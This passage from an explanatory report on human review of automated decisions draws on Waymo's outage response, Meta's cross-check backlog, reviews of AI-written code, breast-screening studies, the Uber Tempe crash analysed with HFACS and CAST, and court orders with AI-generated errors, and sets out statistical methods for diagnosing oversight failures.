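Waymo decided to change when its cars request confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these requests out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It also says Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the outage. The company can now notify cars that they are in an area without power. Its product director said at the hearing that those cars then no longer need to request confirmation at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco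 leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A sudden rise in requests about dark lights now also triggers an internal alert.

Koopman's diagnosis and Waymo's repair are compatible. The queue grew because requests came in faster than assistants could answer them, and a company can fix that by increasing capacity or reducing requests. But removing a human check is safe only if the check was preventing few mistakes, and Waymo has not disclosed how often its assistants told a car not to cross. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants at the time of the hearing, but it declined to disclose its ratio of assistants to cars or how long cars had blocked traffic. Outsiders cannot work out how much of the delay came from having too few staff and how much came from the order in which they answered requests.

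### Meta's cross-check programme

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a queue for human review lasted much longer than the surge in San Francisco, which was over in hours. Meta's cross-check programme gives extra review to posts by listed users, such as politicians, celebrities and business partners, before the company removes anything. While a post waits for that review, it stays online, even though an automated system or a first reviewer has judged that it breaks the rules.

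The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about content. Its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* reports that, according to Meta, a final decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria. One post had spent 222 days in the queue. Meta's target for the first of the extra reviews was 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the violation might be.

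Much of the delay probably came from escalation. A post could go through up to five reviews before Meta removed it, and it could wait again at each one. A single reviewer could end the process by finding no violation, but removing the post required a second team to agree.

The Board also found that the programme persistently selected more posts than its staff could review. Meta said the backlog consisted of posts it considered less serious, but in one case this was untrue. Meta blamed a backlog for its delay in removing a video in which the footballer Neymar shared intimate images of another person without that person's consent. The video stayed online for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Most views of a post come soon after it appears, so even a correct removal five days later may prevent little harm.

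Reviewing serious cases first would have helped in Neymar's case, but it would not have removed the shortage. If all kinds of case take equally long to review, reviewing them in a different order changes who waits but not the average wait.

Meta later reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed users. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* states that 90% of the cases from the first six months of 2023 took 96% less time to resolve than cases in the previous six months. A reduction of that size would cut five days to about five hours. This shows that careful review did not require the long delays, provided the reviews stayed as careful, which the figure does not measure.

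### AI-written code

Faster review and less review can look alike in a company's figures. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose head of technology had asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to complete twice as many code changes each. By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

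He and colleagues split the time for each change into the time spent writing the code, the wait for a first human review, and the period from that review to the end. They had to exclude comments from software because an automated reviewer responds within seconds. Treating its comment as the first review would have counted the wait for a person as part of the review.

After the target came in, changes the company labelled as AI-written took about 3% less time to write than comparable changes by the same developers. They waited about 15% longer for a first review and took about 20% longer from then on. That last period includes any time the change spent waiting for its author or a second look, so reviewers may not have spent 20% more time reading. The AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the comparison didn't account for.

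The company's overall delay peaked when the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. Among changes with a written comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the increase, about 114 at the peak, and still around 73 in 2026. The overall delay fell because the share of changes that received such a comment dropped from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that got an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

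Meanwhile, the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but only tests such as seeded errors could show this. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many defects and that the company was unusually keen on AI.

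Other studies show signs of the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people tended to review a smaller share of changes where there was more evidence of automation. The gap between AI-written and other changes disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey of developers and interviews, suggests that growing numbers of changes lead developers to use AI for reviewing, but it found no support for the idea that this solves the volume problem.

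### How pressure to clear a queue leads to perfunctory approval

Suppose the benefits office has a backlog of 120 cases after a surge, and the manager wants it cleared in three hours instead of 12. With 50 new cases arriving every hour, reviewers would have to close 90 an hour instead of 60, so each case would get two thirds of the usual time. Approving takes one click and rejecting means involving a supervisor, so the easiest way to save time is to approve without opening the payslips.

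If reviewers kept up this pace after the backlog had gone, the average time per case at 50 arrivals an hour would fall from six minutes to one and a half. But if they did so by examining the evidence in only 45% of cases instead of 90%, with the other stages unchanged, the office would correct about eight wrong recommendations a day instead of 15, and a manager who looked only at delay would mistake the change for an improvement.

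A manager can use the same counts to detect rushed reviews. The number of cases that reviewers close equals the number that arrive plus the fall in the backlog. If the backlog shrinks much faster than the office's normal capacity allows, and nobody has added staff or simplified the work, reviewers must be spending less time on each case. The manager can then compare the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch during busy and quiet hours.

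Slow review can also mean that some cases are never reviewed. Meta had a second cross-check queue, covering posts by any user, for decisions that an algorithm had flagged as possible mistakes. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, the system carried out the original decision, such as removing the post. In the spring of 2022, reviewers found that about 70% of the posts they reviewed in this queue had not broken the rules. Unless the posts they didn't reach were very different, the time limit led Meta to remove many posts wrongly.

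He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and tracking them. The benefits office could let small grants skip review whenever the queue exceeds an hour's work, and audit a sample of them later. Some errors would get through, but the office would have logged those cases as unreviewed, rather than as approvals by reviewers who had only skimmed them.

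## Is the fault in the person, the screen, the role or the organisation?

Missed errors at the benefits office could come from a poorly trained reviewer, from payslips that open in a separate program, or from an hourly target that leaves no time to open them. Past records may fit all three explanations, because the same people worked to the same target on the same screen. The manager can tell them apart by changing one element, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the rate of missed errors changes.

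For a month, the office could show the payslips on the main screen in a random half of the cases. The reviewers, the target and the mix of claims would be the same in both halves, so a clearly higher catch rate in one half would be due to the screen. Comparing the month before a change with the month after gives weaker evidence, because the rules or the workload may have changed too. Comparing different tasks gives weaker evidence still. For example, the plans and permission prompts in Claude Code differ in content as well as in number.

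Existing records can suggest whether to change the person, the screen, the role or the organisation first. Each pattern in the table points to one kind of fault but also has another possible explanation.

| Pattern | Likely place of the fault | Rival explanation | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer misses what others catch | Person: training or fitness for the work | This reviewer gets harder cases | Give everyone the same seeded errors |
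| All reviewers miss the same cases | Screen or missing information | All of them took the same faulty course | Add the missing document for half the reviewers |
| Misses rise late in a shift | Workload | Harder cases arrive late in the day | Reverse the order of cases for half the reviewers |
| Misses rise when there is a second check | Role | The office sends only its hardest cases for a second check | Announce a second check for a random half of similar cases |
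| Misses follow a target or a manager | Organisation | The target arrived in a busy season, or the manager's team handles the hardest claims | Suspend the target on randomly chosen days |

### Regression and random assignment

When several elements vary at once, a regression can estimate how much each contributes. For misses, the usual form is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + reviewer + case + screen + hour

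Here p is the probability that a reviewer misses a given error, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of a miss. Each term on the right raises or lowers the logarithm of those odds. Software finds the values that best fit the record of who reviewed which case, on which screen and at what hour.

Suppose the baseline is −0.41, which corresponds to a miss rate of 40% for an experienced reviewer early in a shift with the payslips on the main screen. A term of 0.9 for the separate payslip program would raise that rate to 62%. A term of 0.2 for the last two hours of the shift would raise it from 40% to 45%. The manager would then fix the screen before shortening the shifts.

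The estimates can mislead if someone chooses who gets which case. Suppose two equally good reviewers each miss 90% of hard errors and 10% of easy ones. If their supervisor trusts the first more and gives her 80 hard errors and 20 easy ones, while the second gets 20 hard and 80 easy, the first will miss 74 and the second 26. A regression without a term for difficulty would make the more trusted reviewer look worse. Adding that term would correct this only if the office had recorded what made the cases hard. Random assignment works even for unrecorded differences, because it leaves only chance differences between the caseloads, which the margin of error allows for.

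The elements also have to vary separately. If one reviewer always works the early shift and the other always works the late one, a regression cannot separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the time of day. They would have to swap shifts for a while. Both reviewers also need to see some of the same errors, or the regression cannot separate the difficulty of a case from the skill of the reviewer.

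Sometimes the fault lies in a combination of factors. For example, a cluttered screen may hinder new reviewers a great deal but experienced ones only a little. The formula above would average the two effects, so the analyst has to add an interaction term, which lets the effect of the screen differ between reviewers.

### Do reviewers miss more as a shift goes on?

Case order can produce a pattern that looks like fatigue. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, describes a well-known analysis of Israeli parole boards by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, and returned to 65% after a food break. But interviews with lawyers and officials showed that the case order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually went last. Glöckner's simulations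 also indicate that the original analysis overestimated the effect.

English breast screening allowed a better test because two experts examine each woman's mammograms. A large trial, described in the protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, randomly assigned whole batches to be examined by both experts in the same order or in opposite orders. If late cases simply differed from early ones, experts working in opposite orders would show opposite trends.

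Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's data on more than a million women and 360 experts. The share of cancers detected did not clearly fall as experts read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case also fell, from about 74 seconds to 55. Both trends appeared regardless of the order in which the experts read the cases, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain them.

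The result for missed cancers is less precise than the size of the study suggests. Extended over 200 cases, the margin of error runs from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer to a rise of about 3%. The experts also set their own pace and chose their own breaks, so they could stop when they felt tired, unlike reviewers with an hourly target and a fixed shift.

Reviewers may make more errors when they work longer hours. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Their reports contained major discrepancies in 2% of cases from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations by Hanna and colleagues also found more major discrepancies in long shifts and towards the end of shifts. Neither study rules out the possibility that the late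 cases were harder. The benefits office could test whether long hours are the cause by seeding errors of equal difficulty at random hours.

### Control charts

Even a reviewer whose ability never changes will have good and bad weeks. Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, devised control charts in the 1920s to separate such ordinary variation in factories from changes with a particular cause. The chart plots a result for each period, with a central line at the long-run average and a limit on either side. For a catch rate, the usual limits are:

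p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the long-run catch rate and n is the number of seeded errors in each period. If a reviewer at the benefits office has a long-run catch rate of 41% and sees 40 seeded errors a week, the limits are about 18% and 64%. Catching 12 of the 40 (30%) in a week is within the limits and needs no explanation, but catching seven or fewer is below the lower limit and needs one.

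The limits are wide to keep false alarms rare. With two reviewers, chance alone would put a point outside them about once every two or three years. Replacing the 3 in the formula with a 2 would produce five or six false alarms a year, and the manager would spend time looking for causes that did not exist.

However, wide limits are slow to reveal a modest decline. If a reviewer's true catch rate dropped from 41% to 30%, only about 6% of weeks would fall outside the limits. Analysts therefore also look for runs, such as eight weeks in a row below the central line. This would happen in about 60% of eight-week periods after the drop, but in fewer than 1% if nothing had changed.

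Each reviewer needs a separate central line, because reviewers can differ consistently from one another. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) found recall rates between 3.6% and 5.9% among seven readers at one centre over four years. Each reader had examined at least 20,000 cases, far too many for chance to explain the gap. The gap could reflect different thresholds or different patients, so it doesn't show that any reader was at fault.

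If both reviewers' catch rates fall below the limits in the same week, the cause is probably something they share, such as an update to the AI or a new form, and training one of them would not fix it.

### Two inspectors in sequence

A second check can change how hard people work. Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments that tested for it in simulated breast screening.

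Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of them, and had to ignore the letter F. As in the experiment with circuit boards, they uncovered the images with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much they inspected and for how long. Cymek randomly assigned each person to work alone, as the first inspector of a pair or as the second.

In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. In the other, which had 57, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but that Cymek had prepared. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the images and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked.

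| Average result | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: area inspected | 89% | 89% | 87% | 98% |
| Marks hidden: targets found per block, out of 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Marks visible: area inspected | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: targets found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
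| Marks visible: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Cymek found no sign of loafing when the marks were hidden. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people who worked alone. Part of the gap may have arisen because first inspectors worked harder, knowing that a partner would see their marks. Second inspectors also raised very few false alarms, which suggests they needed more evidence before adding a mark. A questionnaire would probably have missed the difference in effort, because first and second inspectors gave the same average rating when asked whether they had tried their hardest.

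Pairs found many more targets than single inspectors in both experiments. Cymek formed these pairs afterwards by combining the results of people who had not actually worked together. This makes the pairs' scores in the second experiment somewhat artificial, because the second inspectors never saw what the first inspectors they were paired with had found.

Cymek's earlier experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), shows how to trace such a failure to the role. People who monitored an automated system in pairs each found 25% fewer of its failures than people who worked alone, and a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. When they expected feedback on their individual performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pair together did better. The task was the same, so the fault lay in how the role made each person answerable for the result.

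Comparisons in real workplaces need more care. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined whether second readers in English breast screening followed the first reader. For women at their first screening, second readers agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time if they could see it and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, seeing that decision made almost no difference.

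Second readers recalled 0.45 percentage points fewer women overall when they could not see the first decision. But first readers also recalled 0.26 points fewer in those cases, although the second decision came later and could not have influenced them. Much of the difference therefore probably came from the screening centres, most of which always used the same arrangement. Checking a group that the change cannot have affected is a useful test when random assignment is impossible.

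### The same grade, labelled as coming from an AI or a person

A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation because it comes from an AI, or because people tend to stay close to any figure they are given. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) set out to separate these explanations. They gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a wrong grade, and told half that a colleague had given the grade and the others that an algorithm had, changing nothing else.

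The grade teachers reviewed was always 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, while in the lenient version the student had one right and deserved 2. Teachers had a list of which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair grade. They then gave their own grade, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off in either version.

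| Wrong grade | Average distance from the fair grade, labelled human | Average distance, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, in the harsh version, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The label made no clear difference in the lenient version, but the margin of error there was about half a point, so the study could have missed a similar effect.

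Since the label each teacher saw was random, differences in skill or in the students' work cannot explain the result for harsh grades. But the label accounts for only a small part of the failure, because teachers were nearly 1.4 points off even when they thought a colleague had graded the work.

The reason for the label's effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. Yet teachers in both versions rated the algorithm's ability lower than a colleague's, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, and may have adjusted the ratings to justify the grade.

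The benefits office could run the same test on past claims, counting wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately. If reviewers accept wrongful refusals more often when the recommendation is labelled as the AI's, the office could try hiding its source. If the label makes no difference, the manager should look for another cause.

### Changing only the screen

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested the effect of the screen alone in a university writing exercise. Each student wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from an AI model. The researchers had instructed the model to make four sound suggestions and four flawed ones, such as one that cited an invented theory. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 of them also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

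| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

Students were better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones with the requirement. If it had only made them more reluctant to accept suggestions, they would have accepted fewer sound ones too. If rejecting a flawed suggestion counts as a hit, sensitivity (d') was about 0.5 without the requirement and 1.3 with it, while the threshold for rejecting fell only from about 0.6 to 0.4.

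Tao and colleagues analysed the decisions using a regression with terms for the student, the suggestion and the requirement. Some students accepted suggestions of any kind much more readily than others, and a student one standard deviation above the average had about 3.6 times the average odds of accepting. Suggestions of the same quality hardly differed in how likely they were to be accepted. Changing the screen still prevented many of the errors, which a manager who looked only at the large differences between students might have blamed on the students.

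It is unclear why requiring written reasons worked. Many of the students' reasons were superficial, and some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. Students who had to give reasons also took longer, so the delay may have helped as much as the writing. Adding a group that had to wait without writing would separate the two effects. The students had only eight decisions to make, so the effect might fade for reviewers with hundreds.

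A different screen can also move the threshold without affecting sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some saw an AI recommendation, some saw only evidence to explore, and some had no help. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, but their sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the other groups'. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their threshold shifted just as much. In this experiment, training might have improved sensitivity, but only a different screen would have corrected the threshold.

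Redesigning the screen sometimes makes little difference to how accurately people review. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record people use to check an AI agent's work on the web. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people used both versions, in varying order. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the old one, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to measure accuracy and confidence as well as speed.

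### Testing for lack of authority

If reviewers record their doubts separately from their decisions, the office can also use those records to test whether reviewers lack the power to reject an AI decision. The office would have to promise not to use the records against them.

At the rates assumed for the benefits office, reviewers recognise 45 of every 100 wrong recommendations and reject about 41. Lack of authority could then explain at most four or five of the 59 misses. If reviewers recorded strong doubts about 80 of the 100 but still rejected only 41, lack of authority could explain 39 of the misses.

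Reviewers who doubt a decision but approve it may still have the authority to reject it, since approving can be the best response to a weak doubt. The manager should therefore test the rule that rejections need the supervisor's consent. She could lift it for small claims on randomly chosen days and compare cases with the same level of recorded doubt. If reviewers rejected more of the cases they strongly doubted on those days, while their doubts stayed the same, the consent rule would be at fault.

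The rule could deter reviewers because they need permission, because they have to wait for it, or both. On other days, the office could keep the rule but have a supervisor available at all times. If rejections rose just as much on those days, the delay would be the problem, and the office could keep the rule as a safeguard.

Reviewers may also reject freely and have many of their decisions reversed, which is not a fault in itself. In the data from Cooper and colleagues, first readers recalled 58,863 women and second readers 56,292. After colleagues settled the disagreements and, at some centres, reconsidered agreed recalls, 45,768 recalls remained. The final decisions still led to the detection of 9,656 cancers, more than either set of readers would have found alone. Arbitration removed many recalls while keeping most of the benefit of a second opinion.

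The benefits office therefore needs to audit the rejections that the supervisor reversed. If most of the restored recommendations were right, the reversals are preventing false rejections. If most were wrong, the fault lies with the supervisor or the rules the supervisor applies. Assigning rejections to supervisors at random would help to distinguish these, because a fault in the rules should appear under every supervisor.

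Reversals may also affect later cases. The manager can check whether, after a series of reversals, reviewers reject fewer of the cases they doubt or stop recording their doubts. Reviewers who never learn what happened to their rejections may also lose interest. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Langer and Baum, 2026) reports on a real oversight task followed for three months, and identifies the unclear effect of interventions as one source of poor working conditions. The benefits office could easily show reviewers the outcome of each rejection, but this would do little to motivate them if most of their rejections were reversed without justification.

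## How is a failure traced after harm has been done?

Experiments and control charts need many similar cases. After a serious accident there may be only one, and nobody can run it again with a different screen or a different reviewer. Investigators have to work backwards from the harm, using whatever records and memories remain.

Investigators can structure this work with two methods from aviation and systems engineering. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the causes of an accident into four levels, from the mistake of the last person involved up to the organisation's decisions. Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. Investigators using it consider everyone who had some control over events and ask why their actions seemed right to them at the time. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows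 how the two methods differ.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. ATG's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator's job resembled a reviewer's, except that she had seconds to correct a mistake.

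The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
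| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification, it also discarded the object's past positions, so it could not tell that one object was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

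ATG had programmed the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It expected the operator to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her until the second had passed. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not just to soften the impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

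Removing the delay alone might have achieved little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as its settings allowed, the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. With the higher limit that ATG adopted after the crash, the car would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph.

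The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

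ATG banned operators from using phones, and cameras in the cars filmed them. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had also carried a second person, who noted unusual events on a laptop. ATG then removed the second person and gave the operator a tablet to record these events.

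### Reason's layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a pilot's mistake just before a crash. Others are latent failures, such as a cut in the training budget, which may do no visible harm for months.

Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, objected that Reason's theory never specified what the holes were, so investigators could not look for them systematically. They developed a set of categories, HFACS, from more than 300 American naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from other military and civilian organisations. The table shows its four levels and one way to apply them to Tempe.

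| Level | Categories | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception; routine or exceptional violations | The operator looked at her phone instead of the road |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Mental or physical state, personal limits, readiness for work, poor coordination | Distraction and complacency about the automation |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, badly planned work, failure to correct known problems, violations by supervisors | Supervisors rarely checked the videos |
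| Organisational influences | Management of resources, working climate, operating procedures | ATG had no safety department and cut each crew from two people to one |

An investigator who fills in all four rows must look for causes beyond the phone. Shappell and Wiegmann compare investigating only unsafe acts to treating a fever without asking what disease causes it.

The categories also affect where the investigator looks next. A routine violation is a habit that people in authority tolerate, such as driving slightly above the speed limit. An exceptional violation is an isolated departure from the rules that is neither typical of the person nor acceptable to managers. When investigators find a routine violation, Shappell and Wiegmann tell them to look further up the chain for whoever fails to enforce the rule.

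The operator's phone use is hard to classify as a routine or an exceptional violation. She looked down for much of the trip, and supervisors had already caught 18 of her colleagues, which suggests it was routine. But ATG dismissed half of the people it caught, so it did not fully tolerate the habit. An investigator who called the violation exceptional would have less reason to examine the supervisors.

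HFACS covers the software less well. In the 2000 version, all the preconditions concern the operators' condition or conduct. The delayed braking could be classed under organisational influences, as a poor choice of equipment, but this explains little about how it combined with the operator's inattention. Later versions added a category for the technological environment. The four levels also cover only factors within the organisation, so they leave out Arizona's weak oversight of test cars, which the NTSB listed among the contributing factors.

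### CAST and the reasons behind each action

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, also developed CAST for investigating harm after it has occurred. The investigator first sets out the events without judging anyone, then draws the control structure that should have prevented the harm. The investigator records each controller's responsibilities and actions, the information it had and the pressures it faced, then looks for weaknesses that involve several controllers, such as poor communication or changes that made an old safeguard less effective.

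A CAST analysis of Tempe could start with the following table. The actions come from the NTSB's report, but some of the reasons are hypotheses.

| Controller | Action | Why it may have seemed right at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watched a television show | She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving |
| ATG's engineers | Delayed emergency braking | A false alarm could cause a violent manoeuvre, and the operator was there to take over |
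| ATG's engineers | Switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands |
| ATG's managers | Removed the second person | The tablet made note-taking simpler, and ATG could run more cars |
| Supervisors | Did not check this operator's videos | No colleague had reported her, and she had received a reward for her performance |
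| State of Arizona | Required no safety plan for tests with a person in the car | That person could take control |

The engineers and the state both counted on an attentive operator, who may in turn have counted on the car to warn her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had sounded an alert as it disengaged, and she took control three seconds later. Her training had covered the system's limits, so she had reason not to rely on such alerts, but her 73 trips on the road may still have led her to expect one whenever the car needed her. In the emergency, the alert came too late to be of any use.

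Investigators using HFACS would focus on the phone ban and its enforcement. Those using CAST would also ask who the design required to act during the one-second delay, and how that person would know. Stricter supervision might have kept the operator's eyes on the road, but it would not have alerted her that the software was holding back the brakes.

The NTSB report also shows how much the missing safeguards might have mattered. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its emergency braking switched on, varying how the woman moved. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

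After the crash, ATG kept Volvo's automatic braking on, removed the delay, brought back the second person and installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also cut its testing to a one-mile loop with a speed limit of 25 mph. Because ATG made these changes together, no one could tell from a better safety record afterwards which of them had helped.

CAST depends heavily on how well the investigator can reconstruct what people were thinking. The supervisors may have trusted the operator because of her record, or they may have been too busy, with 16 supervisors for 254 operators. The remedy would be random checks in the first case and more supervisors in the second. If neither explanation can be established, the investigator should record both. Explaining why an action seemed reasonable does not make it acceptable, and the operator was still breaking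 a rule, whatever she expected the car to do.

### Two court orders that skipped review

The operator in Tempe was in place but not watching. In two American federal courts in 2025, the review did not happen at all.

On 30 June 2025 a court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit. On 20 July a court in Mississippi issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in schools. Staff had used AI to help prepare both documents, and both contained serious errors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors included misquotations of state law, references to people who did not appear in the case, and invented quotations attributed to defendants.

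The two judges explained what had happened in letters that the courts' administrative office passed on to Senator Charles Grassley. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to help write the draft. Both judges said that every draft in their chambers normally went through several levels of review, including citation checks. In each case, someone had put an early draft on the docket, the court's official record, before that review.

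The failure was therefore at the routing stage. The cases provide no evidence of how many AI errors the judges and their clerks would have caught, because the drafts never completed the review.

Wingate calls the root cause "a lapse in human oversight", meaning that someone posted a draft that had not been through the final review. This doesn't explain the failure, because neither letter states who posted the draft, what that person believed about its status, or why the filing procedure allowed it. A CAST investigator would start with those questions. The draft and the final version may have had similar file names, or the person may have thought that the judge had already approved the draft.

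The remedies only partly address the fault. Wingate added an independent check by a second law clerk before a draft reaches him, and now has staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. The extra check could catch more errors, but only in drafts that go through it. The attached cases may help more, because anyone about to file an order could see if they were missing. Neals strengthened his review policy and put in writing his ban on using AI for research and drafting, which he had previously told staff about only in conversation. The ban may prevent some errors, but a draft written entirely by people can also reach the docket too soon. A filing system that rejected any order without the judge's recorded approval would directly address the problem of drafts bypassing review.

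Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors disagreed with the ban and thought courts had more to gain from using the technology. That dispute is about how courts should prepare drafts, and either way someone has to make sure that nobody can publish a draft that hasn't been reviewed.

### Hindsight

Investigators know the outcome, and this changes how they judge the people involved. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) asked people to read about historical events and estimate the likelihood of several outcomes. He told some of them what had happened, and they rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Similarly, an investigator may see a warning as obvious when it was one of many signals at the time.

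Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the Tempe report that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place". Whether this is hindsight depends on what people at ATG knew before the crash. They knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, because ATG trained its operators for this and the operators routinely met such pedestrians. It is therefore not hindsight to criticize the software for making no allowance for them. Supervisors also knew that some operators used their phones, since they had caught 18 doing so. They can fairly be criticized for not checking operators at random, though not for failing to single out this operator, whom they had no particular reason to suspect.

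Another safeguard is to look at cases that ended well. ATG's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. If a random sample of videos from uneventful trips had shown many operators looking at phones, the investigators could have treated phone use as a normal part of ATG's testing. If almost nobody else had done it, the operator's own choices would have mattered more.

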